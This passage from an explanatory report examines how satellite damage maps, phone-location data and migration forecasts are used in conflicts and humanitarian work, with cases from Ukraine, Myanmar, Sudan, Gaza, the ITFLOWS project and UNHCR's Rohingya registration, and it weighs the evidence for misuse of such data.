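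Users choose how certain the tool must be before it marks damage. At the standard setting, its precision was 90% but its recall only 47%. At a looser setting, recall rose to 85% and precision fell to 67%. Across the country, the tool marked more than 400,000 buildings, about 2.7% of the total, as probably damaged in the first two years of the full-scale war.

The 90% holds only where damage is about as common as it was in the test. At the standard setting, the tool wrongly marked 2.7% of undamaged test points. Take a town of 10,000 buildings, 100 of them damaged, and suppose the same error rates apply:

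- damaged buildings found: 100 × 0.465 ≈ 47
- undamaged buildings marked: 9,900 × 0.027 ≈ 267
- precision: 47 ÷ (47 + 267) ≈ 15%

The national map should be more accurate than this, because the team averaged the results over each building and removed buildings that the tool had already marked before the invasion. But the arithmetic still shows why the tool suits a shelled city better than a town hit by a few missiles. Dietrich and colleagues state that the tool cannot confirm damage to an individual building, and they recommend using it to decide where people should look more closely.

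### Burnt villages in Myanmar

*On the Detectability of Conflict* (Ren, Calef and colleagues, 2020) tested satellite methods on the destruction of Rohingya villages in northern Rakhine State, Myanmar. Attacks on the villages began in late August 2017, and about 688,000 people fled to Bangladesh. UN human rights investigators called the destruction "well-organised, coordinated and systematic". The researchers worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, and at the company Descartes Labs. They presented the work as a contribution to human rights monitoring.

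The researchers started with public fire alerts from NASA satellites, which detect heat in pixels between 375 metres and about a kilometre wide. Farmers in Myanmar burn their fields every dry season, so the team counted only fires between June and October. The satellites recorded 167 in 2017, against a yearly average of about 30. From 2012 onwards, the only other year with more than 10 was 2012, when violence in the region destroyed some 2,500 homes. The comparison covers few years, and the researchers note that the 2017 figure distorts the average.

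The team then checked whether the unusual fires matched the locations of destroyed settlements, which UNITAR and the satellite company DigitalGlobe had already mapped from high-resolution images. It turned the fires and the settlements into smooth density maps and calculated their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one map reduces uncertainty about the other. The mutual information with the destroyed settlements was 0.86 for the unusual fires but only 0.28 for farm fires.

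Radar then showed what happened to one village after the burning. The team used the median backscatter from January to the start of September 2017 as the "before" image and compared it with pairs of later Sentinel-1 images, using a log-ratio threshold of 0.4. The method works here because Rohingya houses typically have thatched roofs and stand among palm trees, so clearing a village looks much like clearing a wood. The first change appeared on 20 January 2018, and the cleared area eventually reached about 1.3 square kilometres. Coherence later rose on part of the site as the authorities built a transit camp there, because concrete and metal structures return steadier echoes than thatch or bare ground.

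The coherence method also marked places where nobody had built anything, and Ren and colleagues suggest that it needs a better algorithm. They report no precision or recall for any of their methods. They already knew where the villages were and when the attacks had started, and used this to choose their "before" period. The study therefore shows that the destruction left a visible trace, but not how reliably the methods would find an unknown case among ordinary fires and building work.

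### Fires in Sudan

The Rakhine fire alerts were too coarse to show small fires. *Near-real time fires detection using satellite imagery in Sudan conflict* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) used images from the company Planet, which have three-metre pixels and arrive almost daily. The paper covers five places in Sudan, where the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023. The five were a market in Omdurman that the army allegedly bombed, part of the city of El Fasher, and three villages near El Fasher. Human-rights analysts had already reported fires or damage at all of them.

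The RaVAEn model was originally built to run aboard satellites and choose which images to send to Earth first. It had been trained on unlabeled flood images. Its network compresses each small image tile into a short list of numbers from which the tile can be rebuilt. If a tile's numbers differ greatly before and after an event, something in the tile has probably changed. The simpler method it was tested against compared pixels directly, which made that method sensitive to slight shifts in the camera angle.

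The team scored both methods by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly identical to the average precision that Quinn and colleagues used for camps. The last two columns show the results when the team gave the model images with eight colour bands instead of four, or four earlier images instead of one.

| Place | Pixel comparison | Model, four bands | Model, eight bands | Model, four earlier images |
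|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market | 0.584 | 0.747 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| El Fasher | 0.447 | 0.695 | 0.471 | 0.646 |
| Muqrin | 0.673 | 0.929 | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| Jaranga | 0.417 | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.671 |
| Sarafaya | 0.686 | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.929 |

The model outperformed the pixel comparison at every site. Atwal and colleagues call the benefit of extra bands and earlier images marginal, but at El Fasher both made the results worse, and the extra bands cut the score by about a third. El Fasher was the largest site and had many separate burnt patches, so it may be the best guide to how the model would perform in a big city.

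The model detects change, and someone still has to decide whether a fire caused it. The study was less immediate than its title suggests. At four sites the "after" image came from the day of the attack, but the researchers analysed it long afterwards and already knew where to look. They say future work needs a way to verify detections and express uncertainty. The method also depends on Planet, a company that can withhold its images. In March 2026, it imposed a two-week delay on its Middle East images because of the US-Israeli war with Iran, as Arana (2026) reports in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*.

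### Battle damage assessment

Militaries do similar work, called battle damage assessment. Like aid workers, their analysts want to know what was hit, how badly and when, but they use this information to judge whether a strike succeeded and whether to strike again.

| | Humanitarian damage map | Battle damage assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Every damaged building in an area | The particular target |
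| Severity | Damage visible from above, in a few grades | Damage inside and out, and whether the target still works |
| Timing | Some time between two images | Linked to one strike, and soon enough to decide on another |
| Errors | Tolerable if the total for a district is about right | Serious even for a single building |

The humanitarian models meet few of the military requirements in full. Even walls and windows are hard to judge from above, and a bomb that passes through a roof can wreck the rooms below while leaving only a small hole. A headquarters may also keep working under a ruined roof. The models grade only buildings, but many military targets are vehicles, runways or tunnels. An estimate that covers three months cannot separate one strike from the next. When damage is rare, as with a single damaged building in an intact district, most detections are false alarms. Knight's survey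 describes a model trained on war damage in Syria that was good at ranking damaged places above undamaged ones, but its average precision across six cities was just over 0.42.

Some people in the US defence community have nonetheless considered using this research. An unnamed inquirer who wanted to automate the assessment of physical battle damage to buildings asked a Defense Department information centre for relevant work, and Knight wrote the survey in response. It covers the Syrian study, Google's Haiti models and xView2. Knight suggests that methods for natural disasters might transfer to battle damage, and that a classifier with few false alarms, working in close to real time, would be valuable to the department. The survey is preliminary, since the centre limits such inquiries to four hours of research, and it documents interest in civilian models but no use of them.

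On present evidence, military use of humanitarian damage models against civilians is plausible but unproven. Knight, DIU, and the Ukraine, Rakhine and Sudan studies report no such case. But none of this work was designed to find one, and armies seldom publish how they assess their strikes, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it has never happened.

Damage maps suit a hostile state's purposes better when the target is a whole community rather than a single building. A government that wants to drive people out may only need to know which villages are still standing, and a map can show that even if it is wrong about many single houses. The government would gain most in areas that its forces bomb or shell from a distance, because soldiers who burn a village themselves can already see the result.

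## Tracking and forecasting population movement with phone data

Phone data can often show where the people of a ruined town went, which a damage map cannot. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, explain that a call detail record typically covers both parties to a call, its start time and length, and the nearest cell towers. A large set of records can therefore reveal who knows whom as well as where people go. Estimating displacement requires only a code for each phone, a time and a tower.

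### From phones to displaced people

Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo (2026) describe their displacement method for DISHA in *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data*. They tested it with Globe Telecom data on Aparri, a coastal Philippine municipality in the path of Super Typhoon Nando in September 2025.

The program first assigns each phone a usual location, using about six weeks of records from before the disaster. It picks the place where the phone appears most often at weekends, because many people spend their weekdays where they work. A phone needs at least two weekend days of data or, failing that, five weekdays. Globe supplied one location per phone per day, but the team could not check how it chose that location because Globe keeps the formula secret.

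The second step is to detect a change. Most earlier methods count a phone as displaced whenever it is away from home, which wrongly includes people who are at work. In Aparri, 12.1% of the phones were usually in a different municipality on weekdays, so the new method treats both municipalities as normal weekday locations for those phones. On 23 September, the first full day after landfall, the older rule gave a displacement rate of 11.3% and the new one 9.2%. Nobody has checked either figure against a count on the ground. Both rules miss families who moved to a shelter in the same municipality, and neither distinguishes people who fled from people visiting relatives.

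The third step turns phones into people:

- displaced people = displaced phones × (population ÷ phones active on a normal day)

This assumes that people without phones move in the same way as people with them. The last step is to add up the results by area and suppress very small counts. Idzalika and colleagues recommend using areas no smaller than a city or municipality, because a phone may connect to a tower some distance away. The results also show where people went. On 23 September, 23.9% of Aparri's displaced phones were in Tuguegarao, a city about 80 kilometres to the south, and 21.8% were in nearby Lallo. An aid agency can use such figures to decide where to send food, but an army at war could use them to see which towns were filling with people from a particular area.

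Globe replaces phone numbers with codes and alone holds the key, but the method works only if each phone keeps the same code from day to day. The codes give less protection than they seem to, since Idzalika and colleagues cite research in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people. Publishing only municipal totals, with or without added noise, keeps individual movement trails out of the results, but the operator still has them.

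### Phones that go silent

Disasters cut power and break cell towers, so many phones vanish from the records. On 23 September, 12.3% of Aparri's phones were missing. The displacement rate was 9.2% if all their owners had stayed at home and 21.5% if all of them had fled, or between about 6,300 and 14,800 of the municipality's 68,839 inhabitants. The team also calculated a margin of error from day-to-day variation before the typhoon, but it was only 14% of the estimate in either direction because it ignores the missing phones. On 28 September, 21.8% of the phones were missing and the upper limit of the displacement rate had reached 31.0%.

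Wartime estimates have the same problem. For their study of Ukraine, Iradukunda and colleagues bought locations collected by phone apps from a data vendor they agreed not to name. They took a phone's home to be the place where it spent more than half its time between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. Of the 25 million devices, only 6 million had locations from both before and after the invasion, so the team could not simply follow each phone from one home to the next. It compared the number of phones in each district instead:

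- phone rate = phones before the war ÷ people before the war
- people now = phones now ÷ phone rate

The team then multiplied every district's figure by the same factor, so that the national total equalled the pre-war population minus the refugees who had left the country.

A power cut could distort this calculation. For example, if a country has two districts of 100,000 people each, and half the phones in the first district go dead but nobody moves, the second formula gives 50,000 people in the first district and 100,000 in the second. To restore the total to 200,000, both figures are multiplied by a common factor of 200,000 ÷ 150,000, or about 1.33. The final estimates are 66,667 and 133,333, so it would look as if a third of the first district's population had moved to the second.

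An earlier study estimated displacement in Ukraine from the number of active Facebook users, but Iradukunda and colleagues report that power cuts in Donetsk and Luhansk reduced its figures to zero or very little on some dates. Their own estimates followed a similar trend to that study's and to a UN telephone survey's, which gives some support to their national estimates, but they had nothing to compare their district figures with. Their two methods of estimating how many people had gone home produced opposite trends. One estimate rose from 1 million to 4 million between February and July 2022, while the other fell from over 2 million to around 500,000. They preferred the rising estimate, partly because of anecdotal evidence that people were returning to Kyiv and the north.

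### Forecasting the next movement

Aid agencies also want to know where people will go next, because tents and food can take weeks to arrive. Forecasting models add information about why people leave and how they travel. One old approach, the gravity model, treats movement between two places rather like the pull between two planets:

- people moving from A to B = constant × (conditions in A × conditions in B) ÷ distance

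The modeller raises each term to a power that makes the formula fit past movements. Conditions might include fighting, wages or food prices. Machine learning models have no such fixed formula and use any patterns in the data that improve the forecast. They can use inputs that don't explain why people move, such as the price of a taxi between two cities, which may rise when many people want to leave.

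Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz, who worked at UN Global Pulse, tested such models for a UNHCR project in Somalia. The models were meant to predict, one to three months ahead, how many displaced people would arrive in each of 18 regions. Data on past arrivals came from interviews at checkpoints and camps. The models also used monthly data on violent events and deaths, market prices, rainfall, river levels, vegetation and illness, along with driving distances between regions. The team trained the models on data through 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020. The table gives the typical error in people per region and month, calculated so that large errors count for more.

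| Method | Error one month ahead | Error three months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a simple neural network) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all earlier months | 6,437 | 6,512 |
| Random forest | 6,471 | 6,754 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 6,555 | 7,195 |
| Same number as last month | 8,594 | – |

A plain average of past arrivals did about as well as any other method, and it was the best for forecasts three months ahead. All the errors were large relative to the average of 3,255 arrivals per region per month. The LSTM's error was only 1,377 on its training data, so it had mostly memorised that data. The models also tended to underestimate sudden surges, when a forecast would be most useful.

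These results are several years old and a poor guide to what newer models could do. But better algorithms alone would not solve the shortage of data. In the Sanaag region, arrival figures were missing for 53% of the months, and interviewers often could not reach areas with fighting. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz point out that a model trained on such records learns to predict the displacement that somebody was able to measure.

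### The Israeli military's evacuation map of Gaza

Both researchers and an army have tracked displacement in Gaza with digital data. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure, of the University of Oxford, used daily figures that Facebook produces for advertisers, along with satellite images, conflict reports and evacuation orders. They estimated that up to 70% of the population was displaced at the peak between October 2023 and May 2024. The University of Oxford's *New study uses digital data to monitor unprecedented population displacement in Gaza* reports that women tended to move before men early in the war, while there were still safer places to go. The research was published long after these movements and was meant to help aid agencies.

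The Israeli military had its own live system, which counted phones by area and compared the count with normal levels. It was a military system from the start, and there is no evidence that anyone built it from diverted humanitarian data or software. It matters for aid work because it used much the same method as humanitarian tracking to help decide where and how to attack.

On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. It then used phone locations to see who had left. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports and its own research, describes a control room in Beersheba with a map of Gaza on large screens. The map divided the territory into 620 blocks, coloured each one by how far it had emptied, and marked hospitals, mosques and shelters. The military reportedly tracked over one million phones, which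 would be nearly all the phones in Gaza, where there were 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war. Officers told journalists that the map informed what actions the military could take in a given place and what types of weapons it would use there.

The military presented the system as a way of protecting civilians. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes data analysts, lawyers and Arabic translators using the map to decide where to direct people through leaflets, text messages and phone calls. An Israeli official told the Post that the evacuation orders had saved lives. Such a map could save lives if it led a commander to hold fire on a block that was still full of people. However, residents told the Post that the instructions were confusing or contradictory and sometimes sent them into areas already under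 fire.

The phone counts also fed into estimates for single buildings. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, reports the accounts of 17 soldiers and officials who described the model. The military compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each of 620 sectors with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

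- people in a building = residents before the war × share of people remaining in the sector

The matching number of sectors suggests that this model and the evacuation map used the same data, although no published account proves it.

### What a dead battery does to the count

Dividing Gaza's subscriptions evenly among the blocks shows how easily this calculation can go wrong. Suppose that every resident of an average block has stayed, but 90% of the phones have lost power:

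- phones per block: 1,041,198 ÷ 620 ≈ 1,680
- phones still on: 1,680 × 0.10 = 168
- share of residents who seem to remain: 168 ÷ 1,680 = 10%

The simpler calculation is dangerous because it counts silent phones as people who have left, so the block looks almost evacuated and a house with ten people in it appears to hold one. The method that Idzalika and colleagues used in Aparri would treat the 1,512 silent phones as missing data and estimate that between 0% and 90% of the residents had left. That range reflects the uncertainty but is useless for deciding whether a building is empty.

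Phones often went silent in Gaza, where Israel had cut the power lines and the only power station had stopped for lack of fuel. In March 2024, the head of operations at Paltel, one of Gaza's two phone companies, said the war had destroyed 80% of the company's more than 500 towers, according to MPR News' *For people in Gaza, the war with Israel has made a simple* (2024). The Israeli military did not respond to questions about that figure. When a tower fails, some phones drop off the network and others connect to a tower further away, so location data can place them in the wrong block.

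Even a perfect count of phones would leave errors in the population estimate. Gaza had more than 2 million people but only about one subscription for every two of them. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* notes that young children and some elderly or disabled people may not carry phones, and that it is unknown whether the model allowed for this. People in a war also crowd together. If half a neighbourhood leaves and the rest gather in one solid building, the formula halves the estimate for that building while its real population rises.

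Human Rights Watch objected that locating phones by cell tower is too imprecise to guide military decisions, especially with so much of the network destroyed. It warned that commanders could wrongly conclude that few or no civilians were present and that they could therefore attack. From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was leading to badly wrong assessments, according to Kingsley. Israeli air force analysts, who had similar concerns, urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones. Eleven officers said the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, which made it almost impossible to learn how accurate the model was.

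Such estimates apparently remained in use. Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine, for its 2025 article *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, that the army was bombing homes it had recorded as empty or nearly empty. An area was "green" if the algorithm estimated that 0 to 20% of its population remained, so the block in the example above would have been green. One source said that all of the area they worked on in Khan Younis was green but "clearly wasn't" empty. In May 2025, a strike in Khan Younis killed nine children of one family and fatally injured their father. The army said that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The article does not establish which estimate, if any, officers used for that strike.

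The military has defended its tools in general terms. It told The New York Times that its methods follow the law but did not address questions about the model. In 2024 it told The Washington Post that its data tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage". Two people told the same newspaper that software combined phone signals with drone footage to count civilians, so the military may not always have relied on phones alone. Just Security expects the military to argue that better information was not feasible early in the war and that a statistical estimate was better than none. Just Security responds that Gaza is small, that drones watched it around the clock, and that a general practice of not looking cannot satisfy the legal duty to take feasible precautions before each strike. This seems the stronger argument for planned strikes on homes, where officers had hours to check, but it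 has less force when a target is about to escape.

The evidence that phone counts influenced strikes, and that the counts were often wrong, is strong because it comes from many insiders who spoke to different newsrooms. The evidence on particular deaths is weaker. Human Rights Watch reports in *Gaza* (2024) that it could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, and that the military had not answered detailed questions sent in May 2024.

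The case also shows why a state may not need an aid agency's estimates. Israel controls Gaza's phone networks, so it could count the phones itself. Humanitarian phone data would be more useful to a state without that access, such as the one the refugees had fled or an invader whose enemy still ran the phone towers.

### Operational data in a public website

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from the evacuation system in the source code of a public website. The military used the site to tell Gazans which areas to leave, and seems to have published the data by mistake. For each of the 620 blocks, the code contained population figures, information on civilian movements, a running total of attacks and whether Israeli troops were present. It also listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each block.

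The troop positions matched the situation in mid-November 2023. The population figures were consistent with a census about ten years old, and Just Security notes that over a quarter of Gaza's people had not been born when it was taken. If the military used these figures as its pre-war baseline, its estimates for some buildings could have been wrong before phone tracking began. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the military used them. It reported its discovery to Israel's data protection authority.

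The exposure is documented, but no resulting harm has been proven. The surnames are the most sensitive part for residents. They don't identify individuals, but they show where particular families live, which could help anyone who wanted to punish a whole clan for one member's acts. The troop data could also have endangered the soldiers if it had been newer. A system built to watch a population can therefore create a second risk if its owner fails to protect the results, because others can use them to do harm.

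### Forecasts at Europe's borders

Forecasts raise a different concern, because a border authority could act on them before people arrive. The best-known dispute is over ITFLOWS, a research project that received about €5 million from the European Union. Universities, charities and a private company built a program called the EUMigraTool to predict arrivals of migrants and refugees and tensions over them. According to the project record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, one part simulates how individual travellers behave and another makes predictions with AI. The program also analyses television, web news and social media. AlgorithmWatch quotes the developers' promise that the tool would serve only "humanitarian purposes" and that governments would never receive it to manage migration.

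Some of the strongest warnings came from inside the project. Disclose's *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022) quotes two reports that the French news organisation obtained through a request for official documents. In the first, from January 2021, the project's ethics board warned that people could misuse the tool's information for "stigmatising, discriminating, harassing, or intimidating individuals". In the second, the board warned that EU member states might use the data to create "ghettos of migrants", and that forecasts of new arrivals could increase hate speech in the places where they were expected. Alexander Kjærum of the Danish Refugee Council, who sat on the project's board of users, told Disclose that governments might use the information to "throw up more barbed wire".

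ITFLOWS replied that the documents were unpublished drafts which the European Commission had not approved, which disputes their status but in effect confirms that they are genuine. The project's coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, insisted that nobody would misuse the tool and said that it would help countries direct resources to new arrivals. The effect of the warnings is less clear. In September 2021, Alexandra Xanthaki, a member of the ethics board, complained at an online meeting that the technical staff seemed to be ignoring the board's work on human rights. A later report, ITFLOWS (2023), describes an independent ethics board that spent most of the project's second year monitoring the tool and took part in assessments of its impact. Ethical review therefore continued, but that does not show that it controlled what the programmers built.

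The promise to keep the tool away from governments also looks doubtful. The Italian Red Cross, which interviewed 30 migrants for the project, told Disclose that the Italian authorities would use the information to analyse migration routes and people's reasons for travelling. Frontex, the EU's border agency, supplied data and in 2021 named ITFLOWS among the EU research projects with the most potential. The Red Cross replied that the grant agreement listed Frontex only as a source of open data, not as a user. In Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, civil society groups demanded an immediate halt to the tool because authorities could use its forecasts to stop people crossing borders.

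The published record does not show that a border authority used the EUMigraTool to turn anyone back, so this remains a case of plausible misuse. A forecast would be little help in following a particular migrant, and governments have more direct methods for that. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (September 2026) lists GPS tags, devices that intercept mobile signals and tools that extract the contents of phones. A forecast is useful for deciding where to put guards or fences, which affect everyone on a route, including people with a right to asylum. Such use would be hard to prove, because someone who met a new patrol at the border would have no way of knowing that officials had used a forecast to place it there.

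## The Rohingya registration and the transfer of data to Myanmar

Unlike a forecast of arrivals at a border, an aid register identifies individuals. From 2018, UNHCR and the government of Bangladesh registered more than 850,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State in Myanmar. Most had fled a campaign by Myanmar's army in 2017. Bangladesh sent about 829,000 names to Myanmar, with photographs, thumbprints and other details, so that Myanmar could decide whom it would take back. UNHCR and both governments confirm the transfer. The dispute is about whether the refugees knew about it and were free to refuse, and whether it protected or endangered them.

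### From a return agreement to a register

Bangladesh already had two sets of records when the joint registration began. The government had registered refugees and taken their biometrics in 2017. From 4 October 2017, officials and UNHCR staff went from shelter to shelter, recording each family's needs and location and giving it a card with a unique number (UNHCR, 2018). This was enough for distributing aid, but an independent evaluation of UNHCR's work found that the lists for Myanmar would need more detail on families and places of origin than the government's first registration had collected.

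The lists were part of a deal on returns that Bangladesh and Myanmar signed on 23 November 2017, according to Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The deal required Bangladesh to vet refugees before Myanmar made its own assessment. UNHCR (2017) stressed that it was not a party to the deal, although the text mentions the agency. In January 2018, officials agreed on the practical details, according to the ministry's *Physical Arrangement for Rohingya Return Finalized* (2018). Myanmar would verify and receive people family by family, and returns would preferably finish within two years of starting. The agreement on verification also let the governments use UN agencies' data "for reference, as and when necessary".

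The verification form asked for names, dates and places of birth, parents' names, an address in Myanmar, a profession and a family photograph. Officials gave different accounts of who would fill it in. In The Daily Star's *Refugees need to feel safe enough to return*, one said every Rohingya family would receive the form and Myanmar would scrutinise the answers. In Radio Free Asia's *Bangladesh*, another said the form was only for refugees who wanted to go back and whom Myanmar had already recognised as residents. Under this narrower plan, Myanmar would have received completed forms only for people who had chosen to return.

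UNHCR signed its own data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in the same month. It told Human Rights Watch it could not release the text without the government's permission, and the government did not answer a request for a copy. Outsiders therefore cannot check what data UNHCR agreed to share or what limits it set on passing that data to Myanmar. UNHCR listed its own "prior written authorization to disclose" among the factors it had considered, which suggests it had some power to block a transfer.

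Bangladesh sent its first list, of 8,032 people, in February 2018, before the joint registration started. The Irrawaddy described them as refugees willing to return. But *Myanmar begins verifying Rohingya refugees on repatriation list* reported that more than 6,500 of them lived in a no-man's-land on the border, where refugees were protesting against the repatriation process. The Express Tribune reported that officials had earlier planned a list of 100,000 people picked at random from the registered refugees. A person could therefore be listed without ever having asked to go home.

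### What Myanmar received

The joint registration began on 21 June 2018. Staff interviewed refugees, looked at any old identity papers or birth certificates they had, and recorded their families, their places of origin and their relatives abroad. They took fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of everyone over 12. UN Geneva's *Regular Press Briefing by the Information Service* (2018) records UNHCR's stated purposes at the time, including protection, aid, population statistics and "ultimately solutions". UNHCR also said the registration would establish where people came from and help preserve their right to return. UNHCR supplied the computers, the scanners and its own biometric software.

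At the end, each refugee over 12 received a Smart Card, a plastic identity card that gave access to food, health care and other services. For many it was their first identity document. The card carries the logos of UNHCR and the government and a promise that nobody will forcibly return the holder to Myanmar, according to UNHCR's *Bangladesh Refugee Emergency Factsheet* (2019). UNHCR also persuaded the government to print the phrase "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National" on it. Myanmar had objected to the wording of Bangladesh's refugee cards in 2018. It insisted that the people in the camps had lived in Rakhine but were not citizens, a member of the Bangladeshi delegation told BenarNews.

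UNHCR had expected the registration to take six months, but it took much longer. UNHCR's *Operational Update Bangladesh* (2021) gives a figure of 852,701 registered refugees by May 2021.

UNHCR gave much of this data to Bangladesh. It told Human Rights Watch that it did not help draw up the lists for Myanmar, but that the names and other details on the lists from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration. These included analog biometrics, such as thumbprint images. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that the lists contained all the data the government had on each person. Taken literally, that could include iris scans, but Human Rights Watch does not report that Myanmar received any.

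The analog format offers a little protection. Fingerprint systems compare templates, which are sets of measurements taken from the ridges of a finger, so a government that receives thumbprint images has to scan them and make its own templates before it can search them automatically. It also has only one finger to work with, instead of the ten that UNHCR's system normally stores. But standard software can make a template from a clear image, so the format slows matching without preventing it. Photographs offer even less protection, and Myanmar had already planned to check the photos on the first list with software.

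### Twenty-four interviews

Human Rights Watch investigated the registration between September 2020 and March 2021. It interviewed 24 Rohingya in Cox's Bazar about their registration, and spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed or taken part in the process. It put its findings to UNHCR before publishing them in June 2021.

Of the 24 refugees, 23 said staff had told them to register for a Smart Card so that they could get aid, and had not mentioned sharing data with Myanmar. An officer asked the other refugee for consent, and he agreed because he didn't think he could refuse and still get the card. One of the 23 read his receipt on the way home and found a box marked "yes" for sharing his data with Myanmar, although nobody had asked him. The receipt was only in English, which just three of the 24 could read.

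Twenty-one of the 24 later learned that Myanmar had verified them for return. All 21 left their huts and hid in other camps because they feared that the authorities would force them back. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they didn't go.

The 24 refugees interviewed were clearly not a random sample. Myanmar had accepted about 42,000 of 830,000 names by then, or 5%, so a random sample of 24 would have included about one person whose name had been accepted. This one included 21. The interviews therefore can't show what share of all refugees misunderstood the registration. Refugees with a bad experience may also have been more willing to talk, and some interviewees were recalling a short conversation from more than two years earlier.

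However, even a small sample can disprove a claim that something always happened. A UNHCR official had told Human Rights Watch that staff "always asked this question" about Myanmar and that refugees quickly understood it. The 23 accounts are strong evidence that this was not always so. The receipt is even stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A person who cannot read a record of their own consent cannot notice a mistake in it. Many of the interviewees were also on the lists, which is further evidence because people on the later lists should have knowingly agreed if the process had worked as UNHCR describes.

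The evidence about the lists' effects is weaker. Human Rights Watch links only 12 of the 21 people in hiding to the 2019 lists, which drew on the joint registration. The other nine may have been on earlier lists that used other records, so UNHCR's data may not be why they went into hiding.

### UNHCR's reply

UNHCR denied breaking its own policies. In its *News comment* (2021), published on the same day as the criticism, the agency said staff had asked every family separately and expressly whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar. According to UNHCR, staff explained the question in the refugees' own languages, confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and told people that refusing would not affect their aid. UNHCR said families who refused were still registered and received the same services as everyone else.

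Some earlier evidence supports this account. UNHCR had already mentioned a formal consent process that covered "establishing the right of return to Myanmar" in its 2019 factsheet, so it did not invent the process after being criticized. One refugee whom Human Rights Watch interviewed remembered a senior UNHCR official telling a community meeting that the agency and Bangladesh would share information with Myanmar "if you agree". In September 2018, a UNHCR registration officer said on a Rohingya radio show that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from.

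But the same officer told listeners that the Smart Card had nothing to do with repatriation, and did not mention photographs, thumbprints or a check on who could return. Some refugees protested the registration in late 2018 because they feared it would lead to forced returns. A UNHCR official then told Reuters it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said that Reuters had quoted this selectively, and that checking whether a person may return is different from sending them back. The two are different, since UNHCR requires a separate procedure before anyone goes home. But a refugee who was afraid of appearing on a list in Myanmar needed to know about the check, even if return was unlikely. UNHCR acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

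The refugees and UNHCR also disagree on whether there was a consent form. A UNHCR official said each refugee signed one, while most of the refugees said they had only answered an officer who was typing into a computer. UNHCR's public statement refers to each family's consent, so one adult may sometimes have answered for the others. That could explain why some people don't remember being asked, but it would also mean that UNHCR passed on the data of adults who had not consented themselves.

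UNHCR said refusals were rare but gave no figure. The totals suggest that few people who refused could have been left off the lists. Bangladesh says it sent 829,036 names, equal to 97% of the 852,701 refugees registered by May 2021, though the comparison is rough because the first lists used other records and registration continued after the last list. Still, either nearly everyone agreed to send their details to the government that had driven them out, or Bangladesh sent the details of people who had not agreed. If nearly everyone did agree, it may be because they wanted to prove where they came from, or because many did not know they had a choice. A count of refusals and an outside check of the signed forms would help settle this.

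### Consent under dependence on aid

Consent is free only if refusing is safe and the person believes it is. *The Promise and Peril of Biometrics in Delivering Humanitarian Aid* (Rioseco, 2020) argues that refugees in the camps depend on UNHCR for almost everything and often have no effective way to challenge its decisions. UNHCR may well have kept its promise to families who refused, and Human Rights Watch reports no family that lost aid for refusing. But staff asked about sharing data with Myanmar in the same interview that led to the Smart Card, so refugees had to trust the promise before they had the card.

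UNHCR's handbook on voluntary repatriation tells staff never to link registration directly with signing up for repatriation, because refugees may think they have to agree to return to get aid. UNHCR replied that this rule did not apply, since it was only helping to check who was eligible and nobody was signing up to leave. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the reason for the rule applies just as much to an eligibility check, since the man who agreed because he needed the card had the misunderstanding the handbook describes.

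The rule on informed consent is harder for UNHCR to satisfy. Its 2020 guidance on asylum decisions requires "a clear appreciation and understanding of the facts, implications and consequences". That guidance covers a different procedure, but UNHCR's data protection policy also requires staff to explain, in a language people understand, why they are collecting data and whether they will transfer it. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them, so even refugees who heard the question clearly and freely agreed did not learn of those risks from staff. The policy allows staff to process data without consent in some situations, such as emergencies, but UNHCR defended the transfer by saying that people had agreed to it.

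The same policy requires a data protection impact assessment before UNHCR enters into a transfer arrangement that could harm people's data protection. UNHCR said it had not done a "full-fledged" assessment but had carried out several risk assessments, which covered consent, limits on use and the format of the data. Human Rights Watch objected that these did not seem to consider Bangladesh's history of forcing Rohingya back to Myanmar. A full assessment was especially important in this case. A former senior UNHCR staff member said the agency generally did not conduct such assessments, which would make the failure wider than one office.

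UNHCR's guidelines on individual cases also state that it "should not share any" information with the authorities of a refugee's country of origin. UNHCR did not technically do so, because Bangladesh sent the lists, but it knew that Bangladesh would pass the data on and asked refugees for permission on that basis. A ban that covers only UNHCR's own transfers gives refugees little protection if a host government can pass on the data.

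Human Rights Watch recommended that UNHCR collect data for repatriation separately from data for aid, ideally with a strict barrier between the databases, and let people withdraw their consent later. Separate collection would remove much of the pressure to consent. Withdrawal would help only people whose data Bangladesh had not yet sent to Myanmar, because neither UNHCR nor Bangladesh can make Myanmar delete its copy.

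### Myanmar's verification figures

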